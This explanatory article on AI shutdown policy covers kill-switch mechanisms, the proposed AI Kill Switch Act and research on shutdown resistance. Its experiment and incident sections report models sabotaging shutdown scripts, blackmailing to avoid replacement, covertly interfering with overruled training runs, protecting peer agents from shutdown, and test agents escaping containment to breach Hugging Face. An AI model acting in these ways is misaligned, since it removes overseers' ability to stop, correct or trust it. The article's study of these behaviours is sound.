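# Shutdown rules and alignment research funding as responses to AI systems that resist being shut down

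## What it means to shut down an AI system

Shutdown policy for artificial intelligence covers the laws, company rules and technical devices that let people stop an AI system that is doing harm or that they fear soon will. Theorists have discussed the problem for years, but it became more pressing from 2025, when experimenters reported that some AI models interfere with attempts to switch them off. This behaviour is known as shutdown resistance (the term implies nothing about motive). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

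Shutdown rules would guarantee that someone can stop an AI system, and some versions would let a government official order a shutdown. Alignment funding would pay for research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including accepting correction. A person can favour both, and much of the argument is about which should come first and whether one hinders the other.

In the United States, shutdown rules were still proposals in late 2026. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study dated October, found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems. The bills would require what is popularly called a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trace the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical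 plant when conditions turn hazardous. They describe an AI kill switch as a way to rapidly interrupt a system's operation or restrict whatever activity is contributing to the incident. This description doesn't specify what gets interrupted, which depends on how these systems run.

### From a file of numbers to an agent

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and it does nothing until a computer loads it. Running the model to get answers or actions is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) private and sell access. Other developers publish their weights, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

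Shutting down an AI system can mean stopping many copies of it, on machines in more than one company's cloud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of some software faults, describes how the company runs its Claude models. They are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more. It used three makes of chip, and its millions of users reached the models through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI.

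When a model runs on several companies' platforms, even a routine repair reaches them at different times. Anthropic deployed the fix for one routing fault on 4 September 2025, and the rollout fully covered its own platform and Google's by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. This staggered rollout shows that "the model" is several installations that engineers have to deal with one by one. An emergency stop needs far less checking than a repair, so those two weeks are not an estimate of how long a shutdown would take.

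A chatbot only returns text, while an agent takes actions through software tools, over many steps and with little human input. An agent can do this because a fairly ordinary program, called the harness, sits between the model and everything else. The harness passes the task to the model, reads the output, carries out any command in it and hands back the result, repeating this loop until the job is finished. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email therefore only produces a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account sends it. So output in which a model resists its own shutdown accomplishes nothing by itself, and revoking the program's password or cutting its connection prevents that output from having any effect.

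That is true, and it is reassuring in the ordinary case, but less reassuring if the agent has already used the first program to get into a second one that nobody has thought to cut off.

### One coding agent, five ways to stop it

OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes an arrangement in which a customer's application sends in a task, OpenAI runs the harness, and the harness sends commands to a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment that can sit on machines the customer controls. Suppose a software firm uses an agent in this arrangement to fix bugs in its code, and rents the machines for the sandbox from a cloud provider. If the agent starts deleting files it should have left alone and somebody says to shut it down, they could mean any of five things.

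They most likely mean ending the task. An engineer at the firm can do that by stopping the session, and so can OpenAI, whose servers run the harness. The next task will start the same model with the same permissions. Stopping one process does not always end the job, because agents of this kind can hand parts of it to subagents, and a stopped session can later resume from where it left off.

If the engineer does not trust the agent with the next task either, the firm can revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let the harness and the sandbox use other services. OpenAI tells customers in its developer documentation to keep two keys separate. One lets the application open sessions and run inference. The other only lets a sandbox connect, and customers should expose only this one to the sandbox, because code that the agent writes can read it. The firm can revoke either key.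 The firm or the service's owner has to cancel any keys to an outside service, such as a customer database. The model may still produce commands afterward, but they can no longer access these services.

Closing one of the firm's accounts is blunter, because it stops the firm's harmless agents along with the harmful one, though other customers' agents keep running. OpenAI can close only the firm's OpenAI account, and the cloud provider can close only the account for the rented machines. Some products already offer several of these settings. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even against an agent trying to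 evade it.

The firm cannot stop all inference of the model. Only the developer, together with the cloud companies that serve the model, can do that, and everyone who uses the model loses it at once. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models kept running. Access to the two suspended models could be restored because their weights still existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, first through Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft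 clouds to be re-enabled separately.

Last, someone might want to halt a training run. The developer can stop the run, and the data centre's operator can cut the power, but neither step stops the agent that is deleting files, because training the next model is separate from serving the present one. People who propose this kind of halt are usually worried about a different danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests setting measurable capability levels, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, at which development would have to stop, and lists chip-level kill switches among the ways to enforce limits at data centres.

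Stopping the agent at any of these points also does not undo what it has already done. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and someone has to close off each of them. Any files it deleted are lost unless there is a backup.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control over a given switch may not be the system's developer. They also note that broader shutdowns cause more disruption. "Shutdown" can mean disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, which is why there is interest in a graduated response, a series of increasingly severe measures that starts with the least disruptive one likely to work. Choosing the right measure requires knowing where the trouble is coming from. In the July incident, the agents belonged to an internal OpenAI test, so closing customer accounts would not have stopped them.

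### Mechanism, order, corrigibility, containment

Arguments about kill switches often run together four different things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different ones.

A shutdown mechanism is any technical means of stopping an AI system, from ending one process to cutting power to a building. A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction to a company to limit or stop a system. A company may have no mechanism that matches the order it receives, as happened with the June directive. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it used the mechanism it had, which cut off everybody. A more precise mechanism would have made the same order far less disruptive. Whether the order was justified is a separate dispute. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments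 but objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process.

A shutdown mechanism can also go unused. Perez describes a man who was trapped by an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them was entitled to. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that a switch is an artifact, while stopping is an institutional practice that requires someone to have the authority to act, recognise when to act, and do so.

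Corrigibility is a property of the model. A corrigible system does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down. This can be tested. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, presents a method that inserts a shutdown request into an agent's context in the middle of a task and records how the agent responds. A good result on such a test does not show whether anyone could cut the power in an emergency. An operator who can cut the power does not need the model's cooperation, at least while the model cannot get at the switch or run somewhere else. It also matters whose instructions the model accepts, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

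Containment means limits on what the model can reach. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, when a customer gives a task to the company's coding agent, the system creates a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own copy of the code, and the agent has no internet access unless the customer turns it on. These limits restrict the damage the agent can do while it runs and keep it away from the controls that would stop it, but they do not stop the agent. Containment failed in July, when agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI traced them to its test four days later, and until then the people who could have ended the processes at source did not know they needed to. Loss of control is the usual term for an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot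 readily stop it, and it generally requires more than one of these protections to fail.

### Why theorists expected resistance

The expectation that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than the experiments. Stephen Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008, and *ShutdownMod* cites a line of theoretical work running from his paper to one by Elliott Thornley in 2024. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal does worse at that goal once someone switches it off. Suppose the coding agent chooses its actions purely by how likely they are to get the bug fixed. It succeeds with probability *p* if nobody interrupts, but there is a probability *q* that somebody switches it off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is then *p*(1 − *q*). Disabling the off switch raises that chance to *p*, a gain of *pq*, so the agent will disable the switch whenever the effort of doing so reduces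 its chance of success by less than *pq*. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, the chance of success rises from 0.72 to 0.9. The agent doesn't need to fear death or have any feelings for this to hold, and the same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal. Theorists therefore call self-preservation an instrumental aim, meaning that it serves whatever goal the system has. One can doubt the argument's premise that the system selects actions by their results and gives no weight to obeying the person at the switch. Corrigibility research tries to make that premise false. Only experiments can show how far it is true of present-day language models.

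### Five positions on what to do

Some people want government to have the power to order a shutdown. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an op-ed on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, calls mandatory standards for frontier models necessary. Others would leave the off switch with the companies and have outsiders check that it works, through structured testing (deliberate trials in a controlled setting, including attempts to defeat the safeguards) and independent verification. Some oppose any law requiring a switch. Others think development should slow down or stop before attention turns to a switch. Still others would fund alignment research before anything else, so that AI systems accept being shut down if people one day need to do it.

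## What has been observed when models face shutdown

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade had models work through a set of easy maths problems, one at a time, on a computer they could operate with typed commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could then finish the set only by interfering with the shutdown program, and Palisade counted how often models did so.

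In the version that Palisade reported in May 2025, the instructions told each model to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it anyway in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, so a single sentence reduced o3's sabotage by about 90%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied whenever they had the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models complied even without it.

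The peer-reviewed version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), is much larger, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It found that models from companies other than OpenAI also resist shutdown. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, like OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. The highest rate despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), though typical rates were lower. Rates differed a great deal between models, and each model's rate also varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction.

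Resistance rates also changed with the position of the instruction to accept shutdown. An application's developer usually puts standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types. OpenAI says it trains its models to favour the developer's instructions when they conflict with the user's, so an instruction to accept shutdown ought to work better in the system prompt. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade instead found that models were consistently less likely to obey it there, and had no explanation for this. The result is awkward for anyone deploying an agent, because a firm would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

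### Were the instructions just unclear?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a more mundane explanation in July 2025. They suggested that the models had been told both to solve the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not clearly told which took priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own version of Palisade's environment.

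The researchers used a stricter standard than Palisade's. After the warning appeared, anything other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, even a brief look around before complying. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed to comply. In the model's written reasoning from the failed runs, the researchers found statements that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. They therefore rewrote the instruction to say that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

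The rewording also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes produced no command at all. It apparently took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, so some of the earlier "failures" were attempts to comply.

Two further tests looked more directly for a survival instinct. In one, the researchers told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. In the other, they used the original wording but sent the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers. With nothing left to finish, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

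Palisade had meanwhile tested several clearer wordings, the firmest of which told the model that accepting shutdown outranked any other instruction. Resistance fell, but Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to accept it even with the task unfinished. This is higher than the 12% from May because Palisade had since changed the set-up, and moving the instruction to the system prompt made the largest difference. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wordings in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

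That leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. One of the Palisade researchers later wrote that he and Nanda both attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive. A small experiment by a reader of Palisade's results supports this explanation. He rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule. The model earned points for finishing the task, but once a shutdown notice arrived, it earned points only if the shutdown happened. Under this rule, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs each, and codex-mini resisted once. When he added a line saying the model would never run again, resistance occurred in at most 2 runs in 100, although a similar line had sharply increased resistance in Palisade's tests. He had tuned the prompt on two of the three models, so their results probably overstate how well it works.

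Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct, and a model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths problems fits it rather well. A critic made this point in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post. In his view, the model follows the reasoning that shutdown would get in its way, and a firm enough instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. Developers can write such an instruction for shutdown, but not for every harmful act that would help with some task.

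One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing two explanations. A model may resist because the shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He argued that the first explanation fully accounts for the results, so they are no evidence for the second, though they don't rule it out. That seems right about this experiment. Google DeepMind accordingly classes the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which neither user nor model intends harm. An engineer whose agent won't stop faces the same emergency either way, but the remedy depends on the explanation. So does the expected behaviour of an agent with no task to finish, which researchers have since tested.

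### Models released since

AI companies have since replaced all of those models. *ShutdownMod* tests seven newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on recorded coding work. The stop requests came at sampled points in each recording and took six forms, ranging from a plain order to a notice that the client had cancelled the task. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the harness to check a digital signature proving that the request came from its operator. There were 63,000 trials in total.

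The seven models usually stopped. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (harder command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

These figures are much lower than Palisade's, but the two tests measure different things. Palisade gave models a mechanism they could tamper with, whereas an agent that kept its operator from ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score on *ShutdownMod*.

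Some of the failures are mundane. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its bug fix was finished but not submitted. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the request, so doubt about who was asking can't explain those responses. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued the next command without refusing or postponing the shutdown, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

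Doubt about the sender explains a lot when the agent has no way to check who sent a request. The researchers also ran the requests as unsigned plain text, and in a separate test they hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent would read during its work. An agent should ignore the hidden request, since anyone could have planted it.

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Did not stop when asked, signature check available | Did not stop when asked, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
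|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looked like one of the more resistant models when it had no way to check who was asking, but it was the most obedient when it did, and it almost never stopped for a planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared compliant, but it also stopped for a planted request in 26 of 32 trials. A low resistance rate can therefore mean only that a model does what any piece of text tells it. A way to prove who is asking made a large difference for most of these models, though not for DeepSeek, and engineers know how to build one. The planted-request figures rest on only 32 trials per model.

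### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 AI models would resort to misconduct if that were the way to avoid being replaced. According to LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, Anthropic told each model that a company had bought it to work as an email agent, gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing, and let it read the company's email archive. LawAI reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid replacement or shutdown.

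All of this happened in simulations that the experimenters designed so that the model could achieve its goal or survive only through misconduct. Such tests are useful for finding out whether a model will refuse to misbehave under that pressure, but they are poor evidence of how often it will face such a choice. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios.

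*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In the scenario closest to shutdown, a model working as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory has objected to a planned training run, but the project lead overrules it and says the decision is final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly, blocking or altering the training without permission and then telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7.

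Nobody in that scenario tries to switch the agent off, but it is still relevant because the model overrode a decision made by a human with authority. Lynch and colleagues add that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern in other settings, including one in which an agent faced shutdown. An open override is much easier to deal with than a hidden one, since the team at least knows it has to intervene.

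### Agents that protect other agents

In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models will also protect each other. According to Fortune (2026), the models they tested used deception, data theft and sabotage to keep another model from being turned off, which the researchers call peer preservation. A later supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reports the same behavior in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two coding tools that developers use, so the finding does not depend on a harness the researchers built.

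It is unclear why models do this. The researchers suggested to Fortune that models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers, or that models have a general aversion to harming other agents. Sceptics think that talk of loyalty assumes too much. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that the behaviour is statistical mimicry of human social life, and quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks it more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things" and to study them further. This objection is about motive, and whatever the motive, supervision has failed if an agent won't switch off another agent it supervises.

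Knecht and colleagues, in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), tested agents that had no task to finish before a shutdown. According to a German press account, etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, asked the agents only to explore their environment. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

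Newspapers have misreported the 38.3% figure. The summary of *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), a Stuttgarter Zeitung interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, says that 38% of AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown. The figure is a share of runs, not agents, and it concerns the shutdown of a partner, not the agent's own.

The sabotage rate rose when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final. It fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the group, and fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. An explicit ban on interfering reduced sabotage only partly. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but the rate climbed again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

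An agent can therefore sabotage shutdown without having an unfinished task, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation that Palisade and Google DeepMind share. But the sabotage stops as soon as the agent has other work to do, so it is hard to attribute to a strong drive to protect its partners. The results may have more to do with how an idle agent behaves when a switch is the most conspicuous thing in its surroundings. If so, an agent with a job unrelated to the switch is a much smaller worry, and an agent whose job is to supervise and shut down other agents is a larger one. Companies are now starting to build these supervising agents.

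### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

The most serious real incident of 2026 also involved agents acting as a group. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes the coordination as secret.

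METR thinks the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. If so, the attack was an extreme attempt to do well on a test, which is closer to what Palisade saw with its maths problems than to an escape. METR has also documented cases in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. The headline of i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) says such agents "sacrifice themselves", which here means giving up success at a task. These cases don't show whether an agent would accept or resist being switched off.

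Lawmakers now cite the breach as grounds for shutdown rules, but there is no sign that any agent resisted a command to stop during the attack. There was hardly any opportunity to resist, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. The agents did go far beyond what OpenAI had permitted. OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew, and nobody has established that any agent resisted then either.

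The breach is thus evidence of failed containment and late detection, not of shutdown resistance. It is still relevant to shutdown rules, but a law that only required OpenAI to have an off switch would have changed little in those three days.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online during an evaluation. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says they did so "with a heap of deception". Anderson describes Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. He also recounts a hacking campaign in which a group of people split the work among sub-agents to get past the model's safeguards. The agents in that campaign served the people operating them, but the developer had reason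 to want them stopped.

Lynch and colleagues recall what is perhaps the nearest case to open defiance outside a laboratory. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The maintainer was not the agent's operator, though, and he had not told it to stop.

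### From test rates to deployed agents

These percentages are unreliable forecasts of how often an agent would ignore a stop command. The easiest problem to address is sample size. If a model's true rate of resistance is *r*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 1,000 runs, this probability stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's perfect score therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 400, and according to the post reporting it, more runs might turn up some resistance. By the same 5% threshold, a model that showed no resistance in 20 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 14%.

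Even a low refusal rate can matter when there are many agents. If an operator had sent a stop request to all 1,200 agents in the July test, about four would have carried on at a rate of 0.3%, and about 140 at Qwen's rate of 11.7%. Repeating the request would help a great deal if refusals were random, but much less if an agent had a lasting reason to refuse, such as work it had not yet submitted. The operator could also end the processes directly, provided the agents were still running where they were supposed to be.

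Resistance rates depend on which scenarios researchers choose, and more observations do not solve that problem. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the details to the models they were working with, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version in which it would fail. They warn against ranking models by these figures. The Stuttgart and Oxford rates changed greatly depending on whether the agents had something else to do. A model therefore has no single resistance rate, and no one has surveyed the situations in which real operators stop real agents.

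Models may also notice that they are in a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. The tests would understate the danger if suspicion makes a model behave better, but overstate it if the model defeats the shutdown because it takes doing so to be the point of a puzzle. Anthropic's 2025 work found more self-preserving behaviour when models stated that they believed the situation was real. Suspicion made little difference in Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs in the fictional laboratory. The model covertly sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 cases where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it did not.

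The recorded developer sessions in *ShutdownMod* partly avoid this problem. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher, while the developer sessions scored 0.79 with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 for genuine transcripts. The 1.4% rate from those sessions is therefore probably the best available estimate for ordinary coding work, though it covers only 50 sessions and averages over seven very different models. It doesn't measure the behavior of an agent that has picked up harmful goals in training, or of one that expects the shutdown and has time to prepare.

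Better figures would have to come from logs of real stop commands and what the agents did next. The companies that run the agents are the ones that could keep these logs.

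## The view that government should be able to order a shutdown

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, doesn't think the agents that broke into Hugging Face meant any harm. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, writes that the model was "just trying to finish its homework", and that this should scare people more. If he sends his son out for milk with $4 and the price has risen to $5, his son comes home without milk instead of robbing a bank. Lieu thinks an agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense, and he cites one that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to solve a credentials problem.

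If a system can do serious damage without anyone intending it, someone has to be able to stop it. Rep. Ted Lieu wants both the developer and the government to have that power. In a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control. Lieu's co-sponsor, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, calls the issue a matter of stewardship, which "means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

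Some companies are voluntarily building the ability to shut down their AI systems. According to Axios, OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But companies can also stop maintaining procedures they adopted voluntarily.

A company that earns money from running a model is also a poor judge of when to stop it. Dahlgren writes in *Just switch it off* that withdrawing a possibly unsafe model means less profit, bad publicity and market share lost to competitors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Sen. Elizabeth Warren similarly concluded in December, from a dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia, that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves.

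David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the companies have enough reason to stop on their own. He told them in September that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). That should make them more careful, but a lawsuit may take years and may fail, while a company that stops loses revenue the same day. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. But government has reasons to hesitate too. Dahlgren mentions the fear of falling behind in an arms race, and President Trump says of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI, wins".

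Lieu's argument about procedure is stronger. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic was an export control, which Lieu calls improvising with a blunt trade instrument. He writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and would rather have a process like the ones for recalling contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since that is easier to withdraw than a million cars, but not for a model whose weights have been published.

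Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. That result doesn't show how many voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown, which is the more disputed half of his bill.

### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Lieu and Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

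An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Those prices apply even if the developer owns its chips and paid less. The bill applies only if the company also operates the system or a product that incorporates it, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

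If the revenue condition applies to each model separately, it would exempt a company's newest and most capable model, which earned nothing the year before. The sponsors presumably intend "such technology" to mean all of a company's frontier models together, and Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the test in terms of a company's yearly revenue from such technology. However, the wording allows either reading. The condition also seems to cover a company that sells products built on another company's model, if it earns enough from them, though such a company can shut off only its own products and not the underlying model.

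The Secretary could fix some of this, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. For each update, the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities, its relevance to national security and how the developer makes the weights available. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

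Open-weight models are a large omission. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August CNBC interview, which his office posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect them because people can download such a model and change whatever they want. He left open including them in an alert system later. The bill's text does not explicitly exempt them, so a developer that publishes its weights and also sells hosted access might still have to maintain a switch for the hosted copy.

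### The switch and the graduated response

The bill would require a company to be able to stop the system's inference, cut off users' access to it, shut it down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. The company would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the Secretary identified as risking a serious incident, or a breach of the law or of the company's own terms of service. That last ground is broad for an emergency law.

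The list clearly includes two of the five ways to stop the software firm's coding agent: closing an account and stopping all inference. It doesn't mention training runs. Lieu told CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models", so a company under a shutdown order could apparently keep training its next model.

Lieu describes the response as graduated by design, with restrictions first and a shutdown only as a last resort. The bill's wording is weaker, since it only requires the Secretary to consider mandating a graduated framework when writing the rules. The framework would include slowing the model's output, limiting users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. It would also include moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which may be the most useful measure for a hospital or a bank. The Secretary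 must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Reports of real stop commands that failed would give researchers evidence they lack about deployed agents. But the AI Kill Switch Act exempts nonpublic information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so outside researchers might never see it.

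### From order to appeal

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The order could demand any of the four actions, but it would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to try milder measures first.

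The company must then preserve the weights and the system's operating records, notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all as soon as practicable. Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible and gives investigators something to examine. The department must check the company's confirmation through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and the Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order.

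A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a model could be off for a week before its developer gets a response. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, and it could presumably ask the judges to suspend the order during the case. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiration date for an order.

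### Four cases

All of this depends on the term "covered incident". It means any of the following, as long as it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
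- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

Disabling a shutdown program interferes with an instruction to shut down, but the definition excludes structured tests like Palisade's, even when the model resists in 97% of runs. The exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for the behaviour. It also means that the best evidence of shutdown resistance so far could never justify an order by itself.

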